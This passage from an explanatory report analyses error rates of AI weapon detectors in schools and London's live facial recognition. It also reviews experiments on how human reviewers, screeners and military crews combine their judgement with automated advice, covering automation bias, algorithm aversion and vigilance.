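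Even if every one of those alerts had been a mistake, the 99% would be the error rate among alerts that reviewers forwarded, not among all the images the software checked, most of which raise no alert. The Baltimore Banner reports "thousands" of alerts to staff since 2023. If the total was 5,000 and reviewers forwarded 4% of the initial flags, the software would have raised 125,000 flags. Spread over 7,000 cameras and two school years of 180 days, that is about one flag per camera every twenty school days. A camera that watches corridors full of teenagers and misjudges something once a month is fairly accurate, but guns in schools are so rare that nearly all its alerts would still be false.

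Even the number of cameras is uncertain. Matthews reports the district's figure of more than 7,000, while The Baltimore Banner cites 9,500, from the inspector general's report. Using the higher number would lower the estimate of flags per camera by about a quarter but would not change the count per 10,000 flags.

The review effort looks modest given what is at stake. At two minutes each, the 400 forwarded alerts would take the district's staff about 13 hours, or a little over three hours for each alert that needed the police. Most parents would probably accept that. The company's staff do most of the reviewing, and the district budgets $560,000 a year for their service, about $5 per student.

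None of these figures measures missed guns. If a reviewer at the company mistakenly discarded a picture of a real pistol, it would be one of the 9,600 and count towards the 96%, just as a false alarm does. The district could measure misses by carrying replica guns past its cameras and recording the stage at which any were missed.

### Detectors in other schools

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania stopped using a different kind of detector in November 2026. The system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, measures how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals near an entrance, and looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. It had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was nowhere near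 that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed environmental conditions for the unreliable results. The district will receive a refund.

Even 95% might have been useless. If it meant that the detector correctly cleared 95% of harmless pupils, a school with 1,200 of them would have had 60 false alarms every morning, and staff would probably have checked alarms for years without finding a gun. At two minutes per check, they would have had two hours of work to do in the half-hour before lessons.

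Hempfield still screens with its OpenGate walk-through detectors. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district is buying more for all five elementary schools for $121,000, after two years of use in the secondary schools. An administrator's decision to buy more of one machine after using both kinds is reasonable evidence that its alarms are manageable, though not that it catches weapons.

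A count of false alarms leaves out the real weapons a system detects. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that an AI detection system in another district identified six real firearms. Finding six guns could justify a great many unnecessary checks. To compare that system with Baltimore County's, a buyer would also want to know how many false alarms it raised, how many guns it missed, and whether a teacher would have found any of the six without it.

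In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system. Matthews reports that the central allegation is that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot. No court has yet tested this claim. The student also argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible.

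Each of those conditions caps the detection rate. Lowering the threshold can help only when a gun is visible on camera and the software scored it too low. If the gun is under a jacket or in a corridor without a camera, the software has nothing to score. A school that makes its detector more sensitive after a miss may therefore get many more alerts without detecting any more guns.

### Live face recognition in London

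London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) runs a facial recognition system whose alerts are almost all correct. The force puts cameras in busy streets and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of about 18,000 entries. After an alert, an officer looks at the person and may stop them.

In its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police counted more than three million faces and 962 arrests. It reported that the system wrongly flagged ten people, a false alert rate of 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. None of the ten was arrested.

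The 0.0003% is a proportion of all faces. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert has more use for the proportion of alerts that are false, and the force's log of individual deployments gives the counts needed to calculate it. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists almost 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, which together produced about 2,900 alerts from about 4.65 million faces. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, or about one in 170. The log lists around fifty more as true but unconfirmed, so the real rate of false alerts could be somewhat higher.

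London's result is so unlike the login example because both rates in the formula are different. The false positive rate is very low, at about one face in 270,000, and the base rate is far higher than one in a million. About one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert, because the watchlist is long and the Met mostly puts its cameras in places it considers crime hotspots. With the same false positive rate but only one wanted person per million passers-by, about four in five alerts would be false.

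An average deployment lasts around five hours and produces ten alerts, so officers have plenty of time to compare the two faces before they approach anyone.

A correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist. In the log for January 2026, two of the 200 alerts were false. The 200 alerts led to 112 arrests and 23 other outcomes, and the police took no action in the remaining 65 cases. Some people are on the list because a court has set conditions on them, and officers who stop them may find no breach. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025), Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that most people the system flags are not wanted for arrest. A buyer of any watchlist system should ask what a correct match entitles staff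 to do, since a high share of correct alerts does not establish this.

London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). At the Met's January rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 180 arrests. The false match rate was very low in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in arrests.

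The Met ran every deployment in the 2026 log at a threshold of 0.64, which accounts for part of its low error rate. Mansfield (2023) tested the force's software for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. At a threshold of 0.6, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000, according to ID Tech Wire. If that rate had held on the street, 4.65 million faces would have produced about 775 false alerts instead of 17. At 0.64 and above, the test produced no false positives, even with a watchlist of 178,000 images, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports. A laboratory test is too small to reveal errors as rare as the 17 on the street.

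Unlike the Met's log, a laboratory test can measure how many people on the watchlist walk past unrecognised, because the tester knows who is on the list and can count the misses. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since done this for another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. It also lists a more permissive setting of 50 among those tested.

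Lower thresholds can produce more errors and distribute them unevenly. In Mansfield's test, false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and black subjects had significantly more of them than Asian or white subjects. The Met has cited the study as evidence that its system is unbiased at the settings it uses. The surveillance researcher Pete Fussey says in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the study does not substantiate this claim. He has a point, at least about false matches at 0.64, because the test produced none at that setting and so can't show how they would be distributed.

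On the street, eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but its significance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half the passers-by were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people about one time in 18, which is just short of the usual standard for significance. If three in ten were black, it would happen about one time in 600. About one Londoner in seven is black, though the share is higher in some of the places where the Met uses the cameras, such as Croydon and Lewisham. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. To settle the question, the Met would need to estimate who passed its cameras and publish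 that estimate alongside the alerts.

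## Adding a human check to face recognition at doors and borders

After a face recognition alert on a London street, a Met officer compares the person's face with the watchlist photograph before stopping them. Although most people are not good at comparing strangers' faces, buyers of face recognition often ask for a check like this because they expect a person to catch the system's mistakes. In experiments, reviewers can catch most of a system's false matches, but they also overrule so many of its correct decisions that reviewer and system together often do worse than the system alone.

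### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. In one-to-one matching, or verification, it compares a face with a single photograph, such as the one in a traveller's passport. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it compares a face with every photograph in a collection, such as a watchlist.

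The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

A one-to-many search makes many comparisons at once, so it needs a much lower false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off a false alert against a list of *N* people is:

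1 − (1 − false match rate)^*N*

At a false match rate of one in a million, someone who tries a gate with a random stranger's passport would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. But at the same rate, 1.8% of innocent passers-by would set off an alert against a watchlist of 18,000. For the 4.65 million faces in the Met's 2026 log, that would mean about 83,000 false alerts instead of the actual 17. If the watchlist had 18,000 entries throughout, the Met's system made a false match in about one of every five billion comparisons.

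The figure for the gate is too optimistic, because impostors don't pick passports at random. In 2015 the London schoolgirl Shamima Begum left Britain on her older sister's passport (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). Sisters look far more alike than random strangers do.

Officers also see different errors at gates than they do with watchlists. Officers at a gate usually see the travellers it refuses, so they can correct false non-matches, but nobody checks an impostor it admits unless staff also check accepted travellers. With a watchlist, the only errors officers see are false matches.

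### How well people compare strangers' faces

A guard who has worked at the same door for years easily recognises his colleagues, even in a bad photograph, but that skill does not extend to strangers. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person gets 20% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces wrong in standard tests with good photographs and no distractions.

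Practice doesn't seem to help much. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on the task they did at work. Software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight faces most like an applicant's. The reviewer had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that they weren't among the eight. Ordinary passport staff were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. The staff had been in the job for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better.

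The task was harder than comparing two photographs, partly because the applicant's earlier picture could be ten years old. The software also made it harder by searching a huge database for lookalikes. An applicant's closest lookalike among a million people resembles her much more than anyone a researcher could find by hand.

### Reviewers who do worse than the machine

A reviewer who makes many mistakes could still be useful if she knew when to defer to the software. Hua and colleagues tested this with 129 people and 78 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and answered "same" or "different", then saw a face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers simulated the system by taking the answers of a real algorithm, which had judged every pair correctly, and reversing them on six pairs that were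 close to its threshold. They told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time, which was its actual accuracy on these pairs.

Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% of the time with the system's advice. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always copied the system.

The paper's counts show where the participants lost those points. In 10,062 decisions, they switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. Switching to the system's answer therefore helped about eleven times as often as it hurt. But the participants still gave about 2,100 wrong final answers, although the system was wrong on only 774 decisions. At least 1,300 of those wrong answers therefore came after the participant had seen the right one. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion,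 the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It caused far more of the participants' errors than automation bias did.

The participants were no better at catching the system's errors, which is the usual reason for having a reviewer. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% after they saw its answer. Six pairs are too few to show whether time pressure made this worse.

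The faces had disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so participants could not look again, as a border officer would. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, kept the faces on the screen beside the system's answer and used an easier test. Their 160 participants scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with help from a system that was right 95% of the time, so the gap between assisted participants and the system was smaller but did not close.

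People who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its advice, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said they did not. Trust helps whenever the advice is nearly always right, and the same people might follow a bad system just as readily, so this result doesn't show that trusting people are better reviewers. A few participants scored 100% with the advice, so some people can improve on a system that is right 95% of the time. But confidence is a poor way to identify them, since participants' confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their scores.

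In both experiments, half or nearly half of the pairs were impostors, whereas at a real border almost everyone carries their own passport. Mueller and colleagues cut the share of impostors to 10%, chose faces to reflect London's ethnic mix, and used a real algorithm that made no errors on those faces. They told participants that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. None of the 110 participants scored 100%, although they could have done so by copying the algorithm's answers.

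### How a verdict changes what reviewers accept

A verdict could mislead reviewers by distracting them from the faces, or by changing how much resemblance they require before they say "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, separated the two explanations. They showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, and most volunteers saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people". Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and the rest saw the opposite label, so the labels carried no information.

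Volunteers accepted two different people as the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labeled "same person" and 17% of the time when it was labeled "different people". It made no difference whether the volunteers believed the label came from a computer or another human.

Two measures from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, show what had changed. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that a reviewer accepts and *F* the share of different-person pairs that she accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

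sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer distinguishes pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. The criterion measures how much resemblance she requires before judging that two faces match, so it works like the software's threshold. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity was about the same under both labels (1.24 and 1.38, with overlapping margins of error). The criterion fell from 0.27 with the label "different people" to 0.05 with "same person". The volunteers were still looking at the faces, but the label changed how much resemblance they required, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to remove the effect.

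Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with a digital surgical mask over one face in each pair. Without masks, volunteers accepted 16% of different-person pairs under one label and 21% under the other. With masks, they accepted 13% and 33%. Their confidence was the same with and without masks, so a supervisor could not have detected the stronger influence by asking how sure they were.

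In a second experiment, Barragan and colleagues told volunteers that the algorithm was right 65% or 95% of the time. The labels moved the criterion at most about half as much as in the first experiment. A notice stating the system's accuracy takes little effort to add, so it is worth having, but the volunteers still got about three in ten masked pairs wrong.

Showing the similarity score is another inexpensive change. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned further towards "match" than those who saw a score, and they became as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. When 90% of pairs match, leaning towards "match" yields more correct answers, but it lets impostors through. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found that adding scores to the verdict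 raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and only on pairs that the software had judged correctly. A score seems to help reviewers see when the software's verdict is uncertain, but it can't help them catch a mistake when the software has given the pair a high score.

### Do reviewers catch real false matches?

Most of these experiments used invented errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested people on pairs of faces that current commercial software confuses. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons, and picked out pairs of different people that an algorithm had given high similarity scores. Each of 801 untrained reviewers then judged 12 pairs, nine showing different people and three showing the same person, without seeing the software's verdict.

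Edakoth and colleagues sorted the false matches into three bands by the strictest setting at which they would still pass. Pairs in the lower-security band would pass at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000. The medium band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the higher band from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lower band, about 10% in the medium band and 21% in the higher band.

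In the paper's figures, reviewers' misses more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%, so their detection rate fell from 91.5% to 79%, or by about a seventh. The paper's discussion gives the fall in detection rate as more than half, which doesn't match these figures.

A stricter setting lets fewer false matches through in total, even though reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of those that remain. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a million comparisons of different people produce 1,000 false matches. About 900 of them fall in the lower band, 90 in the medium band and 9 in the higher band, and one scores above all three. Reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900, 9 of the 90 and 2 of the 9. Nobody tested pairs that score above the higher band, so we don't know whether reviewers would catch the remaining one. The same calculation for stricter settings gives this table.

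| False match rate | False matches per million comparisons | Left after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors at the strict setting because the software has already removed the easy ones, but far fewer errors remain in total. The strict setting without a reviewer leaves 10 false matches, compared with almost 90 for the loose setting with a reviewer. A buyer worried about false matches should therefore raise the threshold before hiring reviewers. Raising it causes more false non-matches, though with these high-quality photographs all four algorithms wrongly rejected 1% or fewer of the true pairs at every setting. The increase would be larger with poor lighting or an old photograph.

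The percentages for reviewers are rough. Edakoth and colleagues chose the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm, so the reviewers saw the hardest cases and would probably catch a larger share of the errors in a typical batch. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the reviewers more suspicious. However, reviewers at work usually know that the software has declared a match, and Howard and colleagues' result suggests that this would lead them to accept more pairs. The results for the higher band also rest on only nine different pairs.

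The reviewers did worse on true matches, recognising only 67% of them. These were also hard cases, because the researchers used the same-person pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest setting. But missing true matches matters wherever they greatly outnumber false ones. If officers judged the Met's 2,900 or so alerts from 2026 by the faces alone and made mistakes at the rates in this test, they would dismiss about 950 correct alerts to avoid 13 wrongful stops. The real loss would be smaller, because most true matches are easier than these.

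Edakoth and colleagues also argue that some algorithms suit human review better than others. In the higher band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst, although all four were similarly accurate without human review. Buyers should ask vendors about this but usually don't. However, each algorithm had only three pairs in each band, so one pair of close lookalikes could account for much of the difference, and a buyer would need a larger test before choosing a product on this basis.

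### Showing the verdict before or after the reviewer decides

If seeing the algorithm's verdict shifts a reviewer's threshold, the obvious remedy is to ask for her judgement first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants saw the verdict with the faces. In another, they decided first, saw the verdict only if it differed from their decision, and could then change their answer. The table converts the results into errors per 1,000 decisions.

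| | Algorithm alone | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's errors that people let stand | 75 | 21 | 28 |
| Correct verdicts that people overruled | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| Total errors | 75 | 77 | 68 |

Asking participants first gave the highest overall accuracy, 93.17%, and was the only arrangement in which the average participant was more accurate than the algorithm. The margin was small, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

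The table also shows that participants who decided before seeing the algorithm's verdict did better overall because they overruled fewer of its correct verdicts. Someone who has already committed to "different" and then learns that the software disagrees has a specific reason to reconsider. These participants caught fewer of the algorithm's errors, because they independently made the same mistake on about a quarter of those pairs and so had no disagreement to make them look again. A builder who wants fewer mistakes overall therefore has some reason to ask for the reviewer's decision before showing the algorithm's, but less reason if the review is meant only to stop false matches.

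Kokje and colleagues also let participants decide whether to see the verdict. Participants asked for it on 26.5% of pairs and did no better or worse overall than when it always appeared. They asked when they were unsure and then tended to accept the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

Unlike Hua and colleagues' participants, these participants corrected most of the algorithm's errors under either order, most likely because their task was easier. Their first answers, before any advice, were right about 88% of the time, compared with 65.3% in Hua and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who is nearly as accurate as the algorithm and makes different mistakes can improve on its decisions.

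### Combining independent judgements

In all these arrangements, the person makes the final decision. Alternatively, the person and the software can assess the same pair independently, and a fixed rule can combine their answers.

Having a guard check faces after the software, which Edakoth and colleagues call sequential, often protects less than the two error rates suggest. Suppose a guard would mistake two random strangers for the same person one time in 100, and the software's false match rate is one in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives one error in ten million. But the only pairs of strangers the guard sees are those the software has already confused, and they tend to look alike to her as well. The worked example above left two or three errors per million, more than twenty times as many.

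The rule makes better use of both the reviewer and the software if it averages her stated confidence with the software's score on a common scale. A reviewer who is certain that two faces differ can then overturn a score that only just cleared the threshold, but slight doubt can't overturn a very high one. This addresses the main problem seen in Hua and colleagues' experiment, where participants overruled good advice based on poor guesses.

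Combining one trained examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy in a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, as Kokje and colleagues report in their work on timing. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people take the same face test three times. Averaging one person's three answers was more accurate than any single attempt, and averaging the answers of three different people was better still, because they made different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Real reviewers gain less because many of them misjudge the same pairs of faces.

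Barragan and colleagues doubt that the 2018 result applies to false matches. They think the people in that study mostly recognized true matches that the algorithm had missed because of a bad photograph or an injury, which a person can easily allow for. A false match at a strict setting, by contrast, involves two people who look alike. Edakoth and colleagues' results partly address this doubt, because untrained reviewers still rejected 79% of such pairs. But the experiment did not combine the reviewers' answers with the scores, so the size of the benefit at strict settings is unknown.

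Independent review is also expensive. Reviewers who see only the pairs that the software matched know its result before they start. To prevent this, the operator has to mix in pairs that the software rejected and pay people to judge those too. This is practical for a passport office investigating suspected fraud or a company issuing badges to a few hundred contractors, but not for a camera on a busy street.

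### Trained examiners

White and colleagues also tested seven facial examiners, specialists who handle suspected passport fraud and compare faces feature by feature. They were right 69.1% of the time, about 20 percentage points better than other staff in their organisation. They picked the wrong face less often, but when the applicant was in the list, they missed her as often as everyone else did. They would therefore be most useful for checking watchlist alerts, where a wrong "yes" does the most harm. The sample was small, and the study can't show whether the examiners were good because of training or because talented people had stayed in the job.

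Carragher and Hancock note that training lasting hours or days improves accuracy by around 6% at best, and sometimes not at all. Scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service, so an employer could gain more by giving people a forty-minute test before assigning them to this work than by sending everyone on a course.

Examiners are scarce and slow, so they can only handle cases that can wait. Police searching a database for a suspected burglar's face have days to get an answer, while a traveller at a gate needs one within about a minute.

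### Leaving out routine review

For a one-to-one gate with good photographs and a strict threshold, the evidence favours letting the gate admit people without a further check by an officer. Heathrow handled more than 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, according to Kokje and colleagues. If all of them used gates that wrongly refused 1%, officers would have to check about 2,350 honest travellers a day. At a minute each, within the 40 to 70 seconds that Hua and colleagues cite as a target for passport control, this would take about 39 hours of work. Checking everyone the gates accepted as well would take almost 3,900 more hours a day. If officers wrongly doubted 1% of the honest travellers in that group, they would also delay about 2,300 more people a day.

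In return they would stop a few impostors, mostly people who closely resemble the passport's owner and are therefore the hardest to spot. An extra officer would probably do more good at the desk for refused travellers, where officers can ask questions, examine the passport, and notice changes since the photograph, such as a beard or a broken nose.

A builder can also let the software decide clear matches and clear mismatches and have a reviewer check the pairs near the threshold, as Kokje and colleagues suggest in the same work. In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 false matches at the loosest setting fall in the band just above the threshold. Reviewers checking that band would miss 77 of them, and the 100 higher-scoring false matches would pass without review, leaving about 177 errors. Raising the threshold to the top of the band would leave only 100, without any review. For a gate, then,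 it makes more sense to refuse the borderline cases and send those travellers to the desk.

With watchlists, by contrast, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as has happened in some police investigations. Alerts like the Met's are rare enough for an officer to spend several minutes on each. She should use that time mainly to ask for a name and a document, which give her information the software did not have. She should spend little of it comparing the faces again, because the software does that better than she does.

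## Keeping human watchers attentive and skilled

Many people who oversee machines spend hours waiting for an alarm, or for a mistake that the machine makes once a month. Unlike an officer checking a face recognition alert, who has two faces to compare, they have nothing to decide while they wait. A more reliable machine makes this job harder because it gives the watcher fewer mistakes to find and less practice at finding them.

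### How long people can watch a screen

Security companies often say that people can watch cameras properly for only about 20 minutes. SecuriGroup's *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring* recommends shifts of roughly that length for the most demanding monitoring. *The Human Ceiling*, a marketing paper from the camera software company Ambient.ai, gives the same figure and cites a 1999 US government guide to school security.

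That guide, from the Office of Justice Programs, refers to experiments that Sandia National Laboratories ran about 20 years earlier. People sat in front of monitors for several hours a day and watched for particular events. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". The guide doesn't define an acceptable level or report how many events people missed, so any percentage a vendor quotes for the 20-minute decline must come from another source.

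A later experiment suggests that the limit depends on the watcher. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, gave people a 90-minute camera surveillance task. Novices and operators from general surveillance work got worse over time, while operators from specialist surveillance work held steady for the first hour and then improved. Overall, participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. If working operators do as badly, shorter shifts will solve only part of the problem, because people miss a great deal even when fresh.

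Psychologists call the decline in performance over time the vigilance decrement. The 1999 guide attributes it to boredom, but Grier and colleagues (2003) describe watching as hard and often stressful work, and cite evidence that performance falls because people use up their mental resources, rather than because they become less alert. The cause affects how a supervisor can help, since more work might benefit a bored operator but a depleted one needs rest.

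### Rare threats

People also miss more threats when threats are rare, even at the start of a shift. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated luggage for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and an even higher share when one in a hundred did. Weapons are far rarer than that at real checkpoints.

Part of the reason is that people stop expecting to find a threat. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain that when targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. People require more evidence before reporting a threat, which is like raising the detection threshold in software.

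A supervisor can partly reverse this by telling staff to send more bags for searching, though more harmless bags are then searched too. When Sterchi and colleagues gave 31 airport security officers such an instruction, eye tracking indicated that it changed how the officers judged what they saw, rather than how well they searched the image.

This shift can make a struggling team appear to be doing well. Suppose a screener finds 93% of weapons and wrongly flags 20% of harmless bags. A few months later, after seeing hardly any weapons, she finds 84% and wrongly flags 5%. Her *d′*, the sensitivity measure from the face-matching experiments, rises from 2.3 to 2.6, even though the share of weapons she misses has more than doubled, from 7% to 16%.

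Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure alongside *d′*. If *H* is the share of threats a screener finds and *F* the share of harmless bags she flags, then:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s*·*z*(*F*)]

*s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among bags that contain a threat. In baggage experiments it is about 0.5 to 0.6, probably because some threats are obvious and others are very hard to see. With *s* at 0.6, the screener's *d*ₐ is 2.4 in both periods, which correctly indicates that her ability hasn't changed. A manager who sees the share of threats found alongside the share of harmless bags flagged can see this without the formula.

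### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a person watching a machine to make two kinds of error. She makes an error of omission when she does nothing because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission when she acts on a wrong alert or recommendation.

Both kinds of error become more likely when the machine is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because if a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and each check takes a minute, a reviewer will see a mistake about once every 17 hours of work, and she may not recognise it.

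Two accidents involving US Patriot air defence batteries killed three people in 2003. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the causes included failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, because the organisation had taught its crews to rely on the system.

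Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

A general warning to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely. Crews need to know when their particular system tends to be wrong, and they need to practice acting on that knowledge quickly.

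### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Two surveys tested how people respond to advice in a simplified version of this task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

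In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Each recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

Overall, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it: 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, that people who know a little trust it too much, and that people who know it well better balance trust and wariness.

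The results only partly support this. The curve shows how often people changed their answers, which is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. And participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's.

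People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often when an AI advised them. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, cadets were less than half as likely to switch to a wrong answer (8.3% versus 18.2%).

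The reason is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but in the adjusted comparison neither this knowledge nor their practice scores predicted who followed bad advice. Military training, the kind of person who gets into West Point, and the three years of public experience with AI between the two surveys may each have contributed.

The cadets also responded to how the survey described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting the tested adviser more didn't help the cadets in the survey, because it was right no more often than the one still in testing. It would be a good habit in a control room, where a tested system usually is more reliable.

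Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds respectively. These figures are probably not a sound measure of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe the rounds as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 of them for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and 44% of those rounds included AI advice. That makes about 519 easy rounds with advice in total, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If the 516 rounds include cases of agreement, a cadet who was right from the start and whom the AI supported may be counted as having rejected its advice. The face-matching experiments, in which people overruled many correct verdicts, are better evidence that algorithm aversion is common.

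A survey like this can show how people react in the first few seconds after receiving advice, and whether groups react differently, but not how a working officer would behave in the sixth hour of a quiet watch, with a commander on the radio and lives at stake. It also didn't test errors of omission, because participants could correct something only after receiving advice. The cadets were also students who had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. An employer can reasonably reuse the test's design with its own staff and its own system's mistakes, but shouldn't assume that its staff will match the cadets' error rate.

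### Automated help for baggage screeners

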